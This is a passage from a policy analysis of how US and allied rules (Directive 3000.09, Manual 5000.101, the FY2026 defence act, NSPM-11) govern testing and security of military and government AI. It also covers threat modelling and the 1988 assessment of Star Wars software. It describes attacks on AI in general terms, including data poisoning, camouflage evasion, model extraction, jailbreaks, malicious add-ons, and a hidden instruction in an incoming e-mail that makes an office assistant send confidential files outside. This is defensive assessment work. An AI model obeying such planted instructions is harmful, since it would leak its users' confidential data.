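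An assessor of a weapon like this should find out what keeps the autonomous behaviour switched off. If it is a single menu setting, a tired operator or an intruder could change it, and the army would then have an autonomous weapon that no senior official had reviewed. The Pentagon forbids commanders to use a weapon outside its approved category, but that rule would not stop an intruder. It also requires protection against tampering, and this setting would be a good first target for a red team.

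An operator may select a "specific target group" for a semi-autonomous weapon. The directive's glossary says that this group cannot be a general class of target, or even a particular model of tank. An operator who tells the drone to hit whatever tanks it finds has therefore not selected a target, and the drone is autonomous. Just Security considers it unclear how narrow the group must be and suggests that "any armored vehicle" might be too broad, but the glossary clearly excludes that example.

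In a harder example from the article, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the formation has scattered by the time the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones are allowed to search for the individual tanks, which may no longer be the group that a person approved. An enemy can create this uncertainty on purpose by scattering, so a realistic test should include a formation that does this.

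The largest gap is in the software that informs and directs the use of weapons, because the directive does not cover cyber capabilities or systems that are not weapons. *Defining Autonomy*, a brief by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande for the Washington think tank CSIS, describes software that combines intelligence feeds, assigns tasks and tracks hundreds or thousands of drones. According to the summary in Small Wars Journal's *The drone is not the weapon. The software commanding it is* (2026), Bondar and Mande argue that the Pentagon defines autonomy by what the munition does and so misses the software that in effect selects the targets. Just Security also finds it unclear how the directive would treat AI agents that plan operations.

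A simple case seems to support this criticism. Suppose the software picks 40 vehicles out of 2,000 and an officer approves each strike. Every drone is semi-autonomous, yet the officer never saw the other 1,960 vehicles. An attacker who plants false reports in the intelligence feed could put the wrong vehicles on the list, and the drones would then hit what the officer approved. Bad data can cause the same kind of error without an attacker. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* recounts how US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school in Iran that they had labelled as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. No review of the missile would have found the error, though it is not established that AI caused it.

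Calling all such software a weapon would close the gap, but it would also cover maps, weather forecasts and fuel planning, since they too influence what gets attacked. Three of the Pentagon's most senior officials can't review every update to them. A rule that covered only software that ranks or proposes targets would be easier to apply.

### The rewrite due in September 2026

On 5 June 2026 the White House told the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and to review it every year after that. No updated version appears to have been published by early December, so the January 2023 text is still the one to use, but anyone planning a review should check for a newer version first.

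The order does not specify what should change. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that it came after the Pentagon moved to make suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models and took coercive action against Anthropic, an AI company that refused to drop contract terms against fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Once suppliers can no longer forbid a use by contract, limits on that use depend more on the military's own rules.

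Senator Ruben Gallego asked the Pentagon in June what it was considering for the update. A defence official told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator had always been in the loop. However, the 2023 text requires appropriate human judgment, not a human in the loop, and sets out how officials may approve weapons that attack without further human action. Michael Horowitz, a former official who worked on the 2023 version, was less worried about the rewrite because he expects the military to want reliable weapons, but he thought it would be useful for Congress to write the human role into law.

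The Senate's version of the next defence act would turn some of the directive's testing rules into law. It would also require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and share details of its AI safety testing with Congress. The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), proposed by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, would set requirements for reviewing and verifying such weapons.

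Incident reports would be valuable because outsiders know little about how the present system works. The Pentagon told the defence technology news outlet DefenseScoop (2023) that it could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. The public can read the questions reviewers ask but cannot find out how strictly they judge the answers.

### Manual 5000.101 and the AI it excludes

The directive specifies who must approve a weapon. The procedures for testing one are in *DoD Manual 5000.101*, which the Pentagon's operational test office issued in December 2024. The manual covers AI-enabled systems in general, so it applies even to the unarmed drone that the directive doesn't cover.

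Part of the manual concerns live-fire testing. Traditionally this means shooting at a vehicle, for instance, to find out whether the crew would survive. For AI, the testers must also include attacks on the data and the model:

- **Data poisoning**, such as the mislabelled tanks with yellow squares.
- **Evasion**, which means deceiving a model with a misleading input, such as patterned netting.
- **Interrogation**, which means putting queries to a system to get information out of it.
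- **Extraction**, which security specialists normally understand as stealing a model or its training data through repeated queries.

The manual's glossary defines extraction differently, as retrieving information or features from data with AI techniques, which is ordinary data processing rather than an attack. A contractor could meet that definition without anyone having tried to steal the model, so the test plan should state what the testers will attempt.

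The manual's most important limit, stated in its opening pages, is that it concentrates on supervised learning and excludes generative AI, reinforcement learning and other advanced kinds of AI. In supervised learning, people label examples and the model learns to reproduce the labels, which is how the invented drone system learned to recognise tanks. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error from rewards, as a drone might learn to dodge in a simulator. Generative AI produces text, images or code, and includes the language models behind office assistants.

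The test office said it left these kinds of AI out of the manual because it had no mature procedures for them, and it promised to update the manual when it did. Admitting this is better than having testers apply methods designed for image recognisers to a chatbot and report a pass. But the omission leaves the systems people understand least with the fewest specific test rules, although general Pentagon instructions on testing and cybersecurity still apply to them. Anyone buying a generative system should check for a revised edition of the manual before concluding that it does not apply.

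The boundary is also hard to draw inside a single product. A drone may recognise tanks with a model trained on labelled photographs and steer with one trained by reinforcement learning. Under the manual, testers should consider each model and the combined result, but its scope excludes the steering model. It would still be sensible to test the whole drone. The manual also requires test plans to allow for "hallucinations" (fabricated output), although these are mainly a problem with generative models, which it excludes too.

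Much of the manual is useful to a buyer outside the United States. It requires independent test data that the developer has not seen, and it calls for testers to help write the contract so that they get access to the trained models, the training data and the developer's computing environment. It also calls for fielded systems that can return to an earlier version or a safer mode when something goes wrong.

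### What Congress ordered in the 2026 defence act

The defence act of 18 December 2025 gave the Pentagon several orders that apply to generative AI. The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) requires a cybersecurity policy for all the department's AI within 180 days (by 16 June 2026). The policy must specifically address prompt injection, as well as jailbreaks (wording that gets a model to ignore its built-in restrictions), tampering with models, data leaks, theft of models, supply-chain attacks, and malicious code hidden in saved model files. It must also set standards for testing and monitoring. A defence ministry's version of the parking enquiry would clearly fall within such a policy.

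The Pentagon also had to report to Congress on its existing AI security by 31 August 2026. The report should cover software that staff use without permission, because assessing the official assistant is little help if many of them paste documents into another one.

The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires the Pentagon to write a security framework for the companies that develop, store or host its AI, and then make it binding through its purchasing rules. The framework covers data poisoning, counterfeit parts, insider threats, tampering and theft. (The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists poisoning under section 1512, but the statute names it only in section 1513.) The strictest requirements, for the most capable systems, should give protection similar to that of national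 security systems. Congress set no completion date and told the Pentagon to weigh the downside of slowing AI development, so a late or fairly mild framework could still comply.

The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) comes closest to requiring an assessment of each system. A team from across the Pentagon, under its chief digital and AI officer, must write a standard framework for assessing AI models, including test procedures and security requirements. The Pentagon must then use it to assess every "major" AI system by 1 January 2028.

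The definition of "major" suits office software better than weapons. A major system must have at least 500 users a year, and either a compromise could cause serious harm or the system affects an information system already rated high-impact. An assistant with 20,000 users could easily qualify, but a targeting system with 60 trained operators would not, even if it could kill many people. Systems still in development or testing do not count either, so the assessment mostly covers AI already in service. The team must also write guidelines for models the department is considering buying, and these could do more for assessment before deployment than the 2028 exercise.

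Two shorter provisions affect the same work. Section 1507 requires the Pentagon to certify specified matters to Congress before it can eliminate certain red teams that support operational tests. Section 1532 bans AI from certain foreign suppliers but allows waivers.

### The White House memorandum

NSPM-11, the memorandum that ordered the directive's rewrite, organises national security AI policy under four pillars. *Adoption* means removing barriers and getting advanced models to staff quickly. *Adaptation* means preferring commercial and open-source AI from a variety of suppliers, and customising it or building it internally where necessary. *Assurance* means that systems should be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, supported by rigorous testing. *Accountability* means that commanders and agency heads remain responsible for keeping the use of AI lawful, including in its effects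 on privacy and free speech.

The most useful product for an assessor would be a set of standard methods for testing national security AI. The Pentagon, acting through the National Security Agency, and the Director of National Intelligence had 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to submit them. Two White House officials review the methods before publication, which is required only "where appropriate", so contractors and allies may never see parts of them. A strategy with baseline AI security practices was due on the same day.

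So was a review of purchasing procedures, meant to bring in the newest models quickly. The memorandum does not require purchases to wait for the testing methods. Whether they should wait is part of a wider dispute about speed, but an official who wants standard tests before a purchase will have to insist on them locally.

The memorandum also mentions an AI test range for national security uses. The range was to be part of a computing facilities plan due on 3 September, and it depends on funding from Congress. Programmes should not include the range in their test schedules until it is built.

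A less noticed order, which gave the government 90 days to issue a policy for governing AI in national security systems, could matter more. The policy was to be consistent with OMB's civilian rules where appropriate. If the policy adopts the civilian category of high-impact uses, software that suggests targets could get a formal risk assessment even though the weapons directive does not cover it.

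| Order | What was due | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1533 | Team to write the assessment framework | 1 June 2026 |
| Section 1512 | AI cybersecurity policy | 16 June 2026 |
| Section 1513 | Status update to Congress on contractor security | 16 June 2026 |
| Section 1512 | Report to Congress on AI security | 31 August 2026 |
| NSPM-11 | Update of Directive 3000.09, governance policy, and computing plan with test range | 3 September 2026 |
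| NSPM-11 | Standard testing methods and baseline security practices | 3 October 2026 |
| Section 1533 | Offices to lead on each area of AI use | 1 January 2027 |
| Section 1533 | Assessment framework | 1 June 2027 |
| Section 1533 | Assessment of all major systems | 1 January 2028 |

The deadlines up to October had passed by early December 2026, but that does not prove the documents exist. None of the three sections of the defence act requires publication, and the Pentagon reports to congressional committees, so it could have delivered everything or very little without the public knowing. A programme manager should ask for the actual policy rather than cite the statute in its place.

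Even published rules may not change what programmes do. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (October 2026) described a Government Accountability Office review in which officials said that the Pentagon's AI weapons and projects did not always closely follow the department's own guidelines.

### Legal review of new weapons

Lawyers must separately decide whether a new weapon is lawful. Article 36 of the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires parties to the protocol to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The United States is not a party, but Pentagon policy requires such reviews. For weapons that need senior approval under the directive, lawyers complete one review before formal development and another before fielding. Among other things, they ask whether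 forces can direct the weapon at military targets and spare civilians. For a machine-learning system, the answer depends on test evidence. Accuracy on ordinary photographs is weak evidence that a system will recognise altered vehicles, so the lawyers also need results from simulated attacks, and new results whenever a supplier retrains the model.

### Britain, NATO and other allies

Britain's main document is Joint Service Publication 936, which the Ministry of Defence issued in November 2024. It applies to AI across defence, including office software, so assessors don't have to decide whether a system is a weapon, as they do under the American rules. It builds on ethical principles from 2022, one of which requires AI to be "demonstrably reliable, robust and secure" but doesn't specify which attacks to try. Defence organisations must assess the ethical risks of their projects and appoint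 a senior officer for AI, whom an assessor can hold responsible.

Most comparisons between allies concern human control, not security. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website, compares the wordings. Britain asks for "appropriate human oversight", and NATO for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" with clear human responsibility. These phrases are close to the American one and about as vague. They also offer limited protection against deception, because when a system is deceived, an officer who oversees it through its own screen sees its false label.

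NATO's principles, adopted in 2021, include testing for safety, security and robustness throughout a system's life. The allies are politically committed to them, but each country chooses its own tests. The European Defence Agency's 2025 white paper on trustworthy military AI is non-binding guidance for member states. It could help fill the gap left by the EU AI Act's military exemption if defence ministries wrote it into their contracts.

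India's armed forces received the Evaluating Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ETAI) framework in October 2024, which has five principles: reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy. Japan's defence ministry issued guidelines in 2025 for AI in the research and development of equipment. They sort projects by risk and subject the riskier ones to legal and technical reviews. Starting in research is sensible because engineers can still change the design cheaply, but it doesn't help with a finished commercial model that a ministry rents.

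### The two invented systems under the US rules

The gaps are easiest to find by putting particular systems through the American rules. The numbers of users below are invented.

| System | Directive 3000.09 | Manual 5000.101 | Section 1533 assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recogniser on an unarmed drone, 60 operators | No | Yes | No, too few users |
| The same on an armed drone, where the operator picks the target | Yes, without senior review | Yes | No, too few users |
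| The same on an armed drone that picks its own targets | Yes, normally with two senior reviews | Yes | No, too few users |
| Language-model agent that proposes targets to 800 staff | Probably not, unless it counts as part of a weapon | No | Probably |
| Office assistant for 20,000 staff | No | No | Probably, if a compromise could do serious harm |

The agent that proposes targets is the worrying case. It can influence more strikes than any single drone, and an outsider may be able to attack it through the reports it reads. Yet neither the weapons directive nor the AI test manual clearly applies to it, and the assessment under section 1533 may come only after the agent has entered service. Until there are better rules, assessors could combine the list of attacks on language models in section 1512, which is a good one, with the directive's questions about time, area, countermeasures and human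 judgment, which are the right ones to ask.

Buyers should be careful with another common measure, technology readiness levels. On this nine-step scale, developed at NASA, 1 means that scientists have observed the basic principles and 9 means that the system has worked in real operations. The scale suits a pump or an engine, which stays much the same from one mission to the next. The drone system could reach level 9 after a successful summer in open country and then fail in snow or against an enemy that used netting. If the supplier retrains the model, the new version may also keep the old rating without evidence that it still applies. A readiness rating for AI would be more informative if it named the model version, the conditions of use and the attacks that testers had tried.

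### What the frameworks require against deliberate attack

All these frameworks call for security or robustness in some form, but they differ in how much testing they specify. Manual 5000.101 is the most specific about tests, and section 1512 is the most specific about threats to language models. None of them sets a maximum attack success rate. That may be reasonable, since a rate tolerable for a system that sorts supply requests would be far too high for one that chooses targets. Each programme therefore has to set its own limit, preferably before the results are known.

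| Framework | Requirement concerning deliberate attack | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Weapons must work against adversaries who adapt, and resist tampering and hacking | Excludes unarmed platforms and software that is not a weapon |
| Manual 5000.101 | Live-fire tests must include poisoning, interrogation, evasion and extraction | Excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning |
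| Section 1512 | Policy must address prompt injection, jailbreaks, tampering, leaks, theft and supply-chain attacks | Depends on the policy the Pentagon writes |
| Section 1513 | Contractors must protect AI against poisoning, tampering and theft | No completion date for the framework |
| Section 1533 | Assessment framework must include security requirements | Major systems need at least 500 users |
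| NSPM-11 | Agencies must produce standard testing methods and baseline security practices | Some methods may remain classified |
| Britain's JSP 936 and its principles | AI must be demonstrably robust and secure | The principle names no particular attacks |
| NATO principles | Members should test security and robustness throughout a system's life | Each country chooses its own tests |
| European Defence Agency white paper | Guidance on trustworthy AI | Not binding |
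| India's ETAI | Safety and security form one of five principles | The principle sets no pass mark |

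## Anticipating attackers, failures and wider consequences

Most rules for government and military AI require an agency to test a system but let the agency decide what to test for. So before anyone designs a test, assessors have to establish what the system will do, who might attack it and which failures would do the most harm. They also have to consider consequences that no test will reveal, such as two armies reacting to each other faster than their governments can follow.

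### Describing the system

A description of the system should cover its intended use, its users, the data it can reach, the actions it can take and the conditions it will operate in. Assessors should write down everything the system's account permits, including what the ministry does not plan to use. The hypothetical ministry bought its assistant to handle mail, but if the assistant's account can also open personnel files, anyone who takes control of the assistant can open them too.

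Conditions matter especially for learned systems. According to the Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), black-box AI components have unknown performance in scenarios that nobody has tested. The invented vehicle recogniser will encounter camouflage, dust, jamming and planted patterns, each of which may be present or absent, making 16 combinations. Testers who try clear conditions and then each difficulty alone cover only five of these, and learn nothing about how the system performs when camouflage is seen through dust. They may not have time to test all 16, but with a written list the official can at least see which ones they skipped.

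The table describes both invented systems and their likely attackers.

| | Office assistant | Vehicle recogniser |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Summarise mail, find files, draft and send replies | Mark military vehicles in images from an unarmed drone |
| Users | 5,000 staff | 60 operators, and commanders who rely on their reports |
| Data it can reach | Mailboxes, calendars and shared files | Camera images, positions and a shared map |
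| Actions it can take | Send, forward and file messages | Put labelled markers on the map |
| Conditions | 200,000 outside messages a day | Camouflage, dust, jamming and planted patterns |
| Likely attackers | Anyone with an e-mail account; a dishonest employee; someone at the supplier | Enemy vehicle crews; jamming units; anyone able to alter the training images |
| What they want | Confidential files, or a false message from a real official's address | To hide vehicles, or to make the army attack the wrong ones |

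### What attackers can reach

The ministry receives 40 outside messages a day for each member of staff. If one in 100,000 contains a hidden instruction, two such messages arrive every day.

The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Air Force, concludes that the service will have to rely on its cyber defences to keep attackers away from its data and stop them querying its models. Such defences would help protect the images used to train a system that recognises tanks, but they would not stop an enemy crew from putting a pattern on its own tank to fool the system. Nor would they stop an attacker from writing to a ministry that uses AI to process mail, because the ministry can't refuse mail from the public.

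Assessors can use lists of known attacks to avoid overlooking any. *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025) offers a method for choosing security controls that draws on ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. But catalogues lag behind the technology. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, urged the US government in *Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) to extend ATLAS, which began with older kinds of machine learning, so that it covers agents properly.

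FDD's comment also describes attackers who write "skills", which are add-ons that give an agent new abilities. A ministry could easily overlook this group. Koi.ai, a security firm, examined a public marketplace for skills and found that 824 of about 10,700, or roughly 8%, were harmful or unauthorised. If the ministry lets staff install add-ons, its threat model should include the people who write them.

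### Mission-based cyber risk assessment

A mission-based cyber risk assessment identifies which attacks would stop an organisation from doing its job. This is more useful than a list of every flaw in its computers, because many flaws would not let an attacker disrupt anything important. The US military requires these assessments. Under *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), a manual from the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense), testers use them to help choose what to examine, and cyber testing must come before every decision to authorise a system.

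One way to carry out the assessment is a cyber table top, a discussion exercise that resembles a wargame. The Department of War's *Cyber Table Top Guide* (2026) divides it into four steps:

1. **Preparation.** An operational team, which includes people who use the system, describes a specific mission. An opposing team, ideally of four to eight people with experience of cyber attack and defence, studies the system and plans attacks on that mission. A control team sets the scope and drafts a scale for scoring the damage.
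2. **Exercise.** The opposing team explains each attack, and the operational team works out what it would do to the mission.
3. **Analysis.** The participants score each attack from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact, place it on a five-by-five grid and propose remedies.
4. **Reporting.** Leaders receive recommendations in order of priority, and testers learn which attacks to try.

In the guide's example, two drones take turns watching a terrorist camp for 24 hours. A sample scale rates the impact of a delay from 1, for under five minutes, to 5, for over two and a half hours. Each drone has at most five hours for maintenance between flights. An attacker could therefore interrupt the surveillance by tampering with the maintenance equipment, which a search for weaknesses in the drone alone would miss.

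In the ministry's example, the opposing team might propose the parking enquiry with its hidden instruction. The operational team would then say which files the assistant could forward, who would notice, and how long the ministry could work with the assistant switched off. Mail room staff may know more about these matters than the security office does.

The Department of War tells participants to concentrate on what a capable opponent could do, because intelligence about a particular enemy's plans is often unavailable. It wants a representative set of plausible attacks, not a complete one. An exercise can also miss attacks that fall outside its scope. In the Mordor example, the planners leave out air traffic control and assume that all satellite links work, so the exercise would not find an attack through either. Results also depend heavily on who runs the exercise. IDA, a research institute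 that works for the Pentagon, described earlier cyber table tops as inconsistent and helped develop training for the people who lead them.

Scoring an attacker's skill and opportunity separately helps testers avoid wasting time. *Assessing DoD Mission Resilience* (Standard, 2025) uses the example of a fictional system that directs emergency vehicles. The enemy is good at attacks through USB devices, so these get a threat score of 4 out of 5. But the terminals' USB ports are filled with epoxy, so the technical score is only 1. A team that looked only at the enemy's skills might have spent days testing those ports. Attacks through the suppliers of two components score 5 on both scales.

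### Ranking harms by consequence

The next table ranks some harms from the two invented systems, using invented scores. Each organisation writes its own scale, so a 5 for the ministry does not mean the same amount of harm as a 5 for the army.

| System | Harm | Impact | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office assistant | A hidden instruction makes it send confidential files to an outsider | 5 | 4 |
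| Office assistant | A clerk rejects a valid appeal because of a wrong summary | 4 | 3 |
| Office assistant | The supplier's service fails for a day | 2 | 4 |
| Vehicle recogniser | It marks a civilian lorry as military, and a commander orders a strike | 5 | 2 |
| Vehicle recogniser | A planted pattern hides a column of tanks | 4 | 4 |
| Vehicle recogniser | Jamming cuts off the images for an hour | 3 | 5 |

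Many organisations multiply the likelihood and impact scores. Here that would give 15 for an hour of jamming and 10 for a strike on civilians, wrongly ranking the jamming as the greater risk. The scores only show order, so an impact of 4 is not necessarily twice as bad as an impact of 2. The likelihood of an attack is also less stable than that of an accident, because it can rise suddenly when someone publishes a new attack method. It makes more sense to sort by impact first and then use likelihood to rank harms of similar severity.

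FDD goes further and recommends consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering, a method from Idaho National Laboratory. Engineers start with the outcomes they must prevent, trace every path to each one, and redesign the system to close those paths. For the assistant, one such outcome is confidential files leaving the ministry without anyone's consent. Requiring a clerk to approve every outgoing message helps prevent this, whether the cause is a hidden instruction, a malicious add-on or a mistake in an address.

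This approach suits prompt injection particularly well because, according to FDD, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has concluded that such attacks may be impossible to eliminate. The think tank also asserts that most agent failures happen because someone gave the agent authority it should never have had, but gives no figures to support this. It admits that the method works best for clearly defined scenarios and also needs monitoring and human oversight. The approval rule has a weakness too, since a clerk who approves 200 messages a day may stop reading them.

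### Methods for consequences that tests cannot measure

A scenario is a short, concrete account of how things might go. Suppose the ministry writes one in which its supplier doubles the price in the third year. Staff have to find out which tasks would stop if they cancelled the contract, and they may discover that only the supplier knows how to sort incoming appeals. They can then decide to keep a manual procedure in use. However, a scenario gives no probability, and it can mislead because each added detail makes the story more convincing but less likely to come true.

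Hazard analysis is more systematic. In one version, which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, analysts take each action a system can perform and ask what would happen if the system didn't do it when it should, did it when it shouldn't, did it at the wrong time, or stopped too soon or carried on too long. For "send a message", an urgent warning might never leave, a secret might go to a journalist, a reply might go out before the minister has approved it, or half an attachment might be missing. Testers can turn each of these failures directly into a test. The method works less well for slow changes in an organisation, because no single action causes them.

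For some questions, such as how many staff will still read the original documents after a year, an assessor may have only expert opinion. Structured expert judgement makes that opinion more useful. In the Delphi method, experts give estimates anonymously, read each other's reasons and then revise, which reduces the influence of senior or outspoken experts. Some organisers also ask questions with known answers and give more weight to the experts who do well on them. This produces a range of estimates that others can check later. However, if all the experts overlook the same thing, the range will be narrow and wrong, and with a new technology there may be few suitable questions for testing the experts.

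In a wargame, people make decisions against opponents who respond. MITRE (2021), a US non-profit research organisation, recommends combining discussion exercises with a red team's technical attacks, and including management decisions and dependence on outside companies. It expects the combination to expose more weaknesses than either exercise would alone. For example, the ministry's technicians might detect a leak within minutes, but its managers might take hours to decide whether to switch the assistant off. Games can reveal such unexpected problems, but they are a poor way to estimate how likely those problems are. If three games out of five end in a leak, that does not mean the risk is 60%, because different players might have behaved differently.

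Public participation gives the people a technology will affect a part in assessing it. Denmark's parliamentary technology office became known for consensus conferences, in which a small panel of citizens questions experts and writes its own conclusions. People who apply for benefits might tell the ministry that they put the most important fact at the end of a letter, where a summary could leave it out. They might also object to a machine reading their medical details, a value judgement that engineers can't make for them. Small panels may not represent the public, and officials are free to ignore them. Secrecy makes participation harder for weapons, although aid workers and former soldiers can make some of the points that civilians in a war zone would raise.

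### Foresight for the office assistant

If the assistant summarises all 200,000 outside messages a day and leaves out something important in one of every 1,000, it will produce 200 faulty summaries a day. Clerks who find nothing wrong in their first hundred summaries may reasonably stop opening the originals, and the errors will then affect decisions. Experiments lasting hours or days can measure this over-reliance, but the ministry also needs to predict what will happen over years. It could ask experts to estimate how checking will decline, then open a random sample of originals each month to find out whether the estimates were right.

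If an official decides a case after reading a model's summary of a letter, and the ministry keeps only the letter, nobody can later reconstruct what the official knew. A hazard analysis could start with the person who will need the record, such as a judge hearing an appeal two years later. The judge would want the summary, the letter, the date and the version of the model. The ministry has to arrange to keep these records before launch, because it can't recover summaries it never saved.

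The assistant may also let people infer sensitive facts from harmless ones. A car-park booking, an interpreter's invoice and a vegetarian lunch for twelve might together reveal secret talks with a foreign delegation. Officials usually decide who may see each document separately, and none of these three needs protection on its own. Checking every combination is impractical, because 1,000 documents contain 499,500 pairs and far more groups of three. Before the assistant arrived, such facts had some protection because searching for them took so much work. *Technical, Organisational, And Strategic Dimensions In Defence-Critical Contexts* describes a related danger, that a language model could show information above a user's clearance even if the user means no harm. The ministry could run a small exercise in which trusted staff use the assistant to look for a fact they are not supposed to know.

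### Foresight for military systems

The effects on the army depend largely on how people on both sides react to greater speed. If the recogniser finds tanks in seconds, commanders may feel pressure to decide in seconds too. The same article on military AI security warns that a mistaken identification could trigger a military response without enough human oversight, especially in unfamiliar situations where data are scarce or poor. Planners could run a wargame twice, with markers arriving every ten seconds and then every ten minutes, and count how often officers question the markers each time.

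Escalation is harder to anticipate because it depends on what the enemy believes. An enemy that thinks the drones will find its tanks within minutes may use the tanks before it loses them. A war game with experienced players can reveal this incentive, but it can't establish what a real government would do under attack.

Scenarios for proliferation need to look further ahead. Enemy troops may capture a drone and study the model inside it, or another country may buy a similar system. The army should therefore ask how its own vehicles would fare against its own recogniser in five years. The article also warns of an arms race in which the leaders gain an outsized advantage and states with few legal scruples outpace those with more. These arguments are plausible but are not based on measurements. The fear that soldiers will lose skills has a closer precedent, because people's ability to navigate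 declined as satellite navigation spread.

### The 1988 assessment of missile defence

President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, which the press called "Star Wars", was a plan to shoot down Soviet nuclear missiles, partly from space. Its computers would have had to track hundreds of thousands of objects and choose targets with little or no human intervention, and nobody could ever have fully tested the system. The US Congress asked its Office of Technology Assessment to judge the plan. *SDI* (1988) examined whether the technology was feasible, whether it could survive an attack, and whether anyone could write dependable software for it.

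The software did not exist and had no settled design, so the assessors gathered expert judgement instead of testing or inspecting it. Their advisory panel included defence company executives and David Parnas, a computer scientist and leading critic of the programme. The programme's chief scientist attended as an observer. At a workshop, the assessors questioned people who had built large systems, including telephone switches and an earlier missile defence called SAFEGUARD.

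They then asked why people trust some large software systems, and identified seven characteristics: extensive use, a predictable environment, a low cost of failure, stable requirements, well-understood predecessors, a simple design and disciplined development. The long-distance telephone network had all seven. The proposed missile defence lacked the first five, and nobody could judge the other two without a design. Its only real use would be in a nuclear war. The Soviet Union would also keep changing its missiles and decoys, forcing programmers to keep changing the software. Each change could introduce new errors and would require new tests.

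Simulation could fill only part of the gap. Engineers normally check a simulation by comparing its predictions with real events, but nobody had data on a mass missile launch amid nuclear explosions, or on countermeasures the enemy had not yet revealed. Backup systems did not guarantee reliability either. The space shuttle had a fifth flight computer with different software in case the other four failed, but before one early launch it could not synchronise with them, which delayed the flight.

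The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that there was a "significant probability" of catastrophic failure the first time the missile defense system was used in a real war. It gave no number for this probability, describing it as "large enough to take seriously," but it defined catastrophic failure as a drop of at least 90% in performance. A system designed to destroy 10,000 warheads would have failed catastrophically if it stopped only 1,000. The office called this threshold arbitrary, but the definition made clear what was being debated.

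The office also criticised the programme's threat model. Officials assumed that American technology would stay ahead, and neither they nor their contractors had seriously studied what would happen if both countries had comparable defences in space. The office suspected that such a balance would reward whichever side attacked the other's defences first.

The assessors set out several options for Congress, from accepting the programme's schedule to returning to more modest research, but did not tell it to cancel the programme. They also acknowledged that a doubtful defence might still deter an attack, since Soviet planners could not be sure it would fail.

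News reports dropped some of this caution. The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Says 'Star Wars' Wouldn't Work* reported that the system "likely would" fail catastrophically, a stronger claim than a significant probability. A later item in the same newspaper, *The World* (1988), was roughly accurate in saying that the software might fail the first and only time it was used. If assessors gave even a rough numerical range, reporters would be less likely to make this mistake, though critics might attack the number.

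### How the programme's defenders answered

Programme officials replied that the software problems were manageable and that the military had deployed other systems, including the Minuteman missile, without complete testing. *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* (1989), published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, made the same argument more fully.

Its main proposal was to decentralise the system into thousands of small interceptors, each with its own computer. These would need much simpler programs than one central system, and the failure of one would not disable the rest. An earlier Pentagon panel had estimated that doing the same job without any coordination would take only about 20% more weapons. Decentralising is a good answer to the complaint about complexity, but it doesn't deal with shared errors. The Office of Technology Assessment had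 pointed out that copies of a faulty program fail in the same way under the same conditions. In January 1990, for example, separate switching computers across AT&T's long-distance network shut down repeatedly because they all ran the same flawed new software, and about half of all calls failed for nine hours.

The Heritage Foundation also argued that simulation was a fair test, because a program cannot distinguish a simulated attack from a real one. That is true, but the test helps only if the simulated attack resembles the real one, which the enemy would design. The foundation added that a human commander would have to authorise the system to open fire. This would guard against an accidental start but do little about a software error during a battle, and the foundation accepted that there would be little time for repairs.

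Its strongest point was that critics applied a double standard. The United States had never launched a full-scale nuclear attack to check that its missiles worked, yet it based its security on them. The assessors had noted this themselves. How much the lack of a full test matters depends on how a country uses the system. A substantial chance of failure may be tolerable if the defence merely adds to an enemy's doubts, but it could be disastrous if the government gives up other protection because it trusts the defence.

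The two sides disagreed even on the size of comparable software. The foundation said the Navy's Aegis air defence system had about 16 million lines of code, whereas the assessors put its ship combat software at about 2 million instructions. The two sides may have counted different parts of the system.

The seven characteristics are still a useful checklist. The ministry can use its assistant extensively while failures do little harm, by letting it draft messages for a year before it may send any. The army has fewer such options. It can fly the recogniser on many exercises, but the requirements for the recogniser will change whenever the enemy adapts, and the enemy will use some tricks for the first time in battle.

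### How accurate such foresight has been

The United States never built the system that the assessors examined, so nobody can say whether it would have failed. A few of their forecasts can be checked, however. They expected ground-launched interceptors to be ready before space-based ones, and the United States installed its first long-range interceptors in Alaska in 2004, when it had none in orbit. They were also right that 1995 to 2000 was a very optimistic period for the first deployment. But their projections treated the Soviet Union as the opponent through 2015, and it dissolved in 1991.

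Broader studies of expert forecasting have had mixed results. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics. On average, the experts did little better than chance and worse than simple statistical rules. Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti (2018) checked forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020 and rated their overall accuracy as quite high. It may be easier to predict what engineers will build than what governments will do with it. If so, assessors should be more confident about what the recogniser's successors will be able to do than about whether they will cause a war.

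None of this shows how well table tops predict attacks. The Department of War calls them highly effective for deciding what to test, but that is its opinion of a method it promotes. A ministry could collect better evidence by keeping the opposing team's list of attacks and comparing it with the attacks that the red team and real attackers later carry out successfully. If most successful attacks were missing from the list, the ministry should change the method or the people.

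### Does it delay useful technology?

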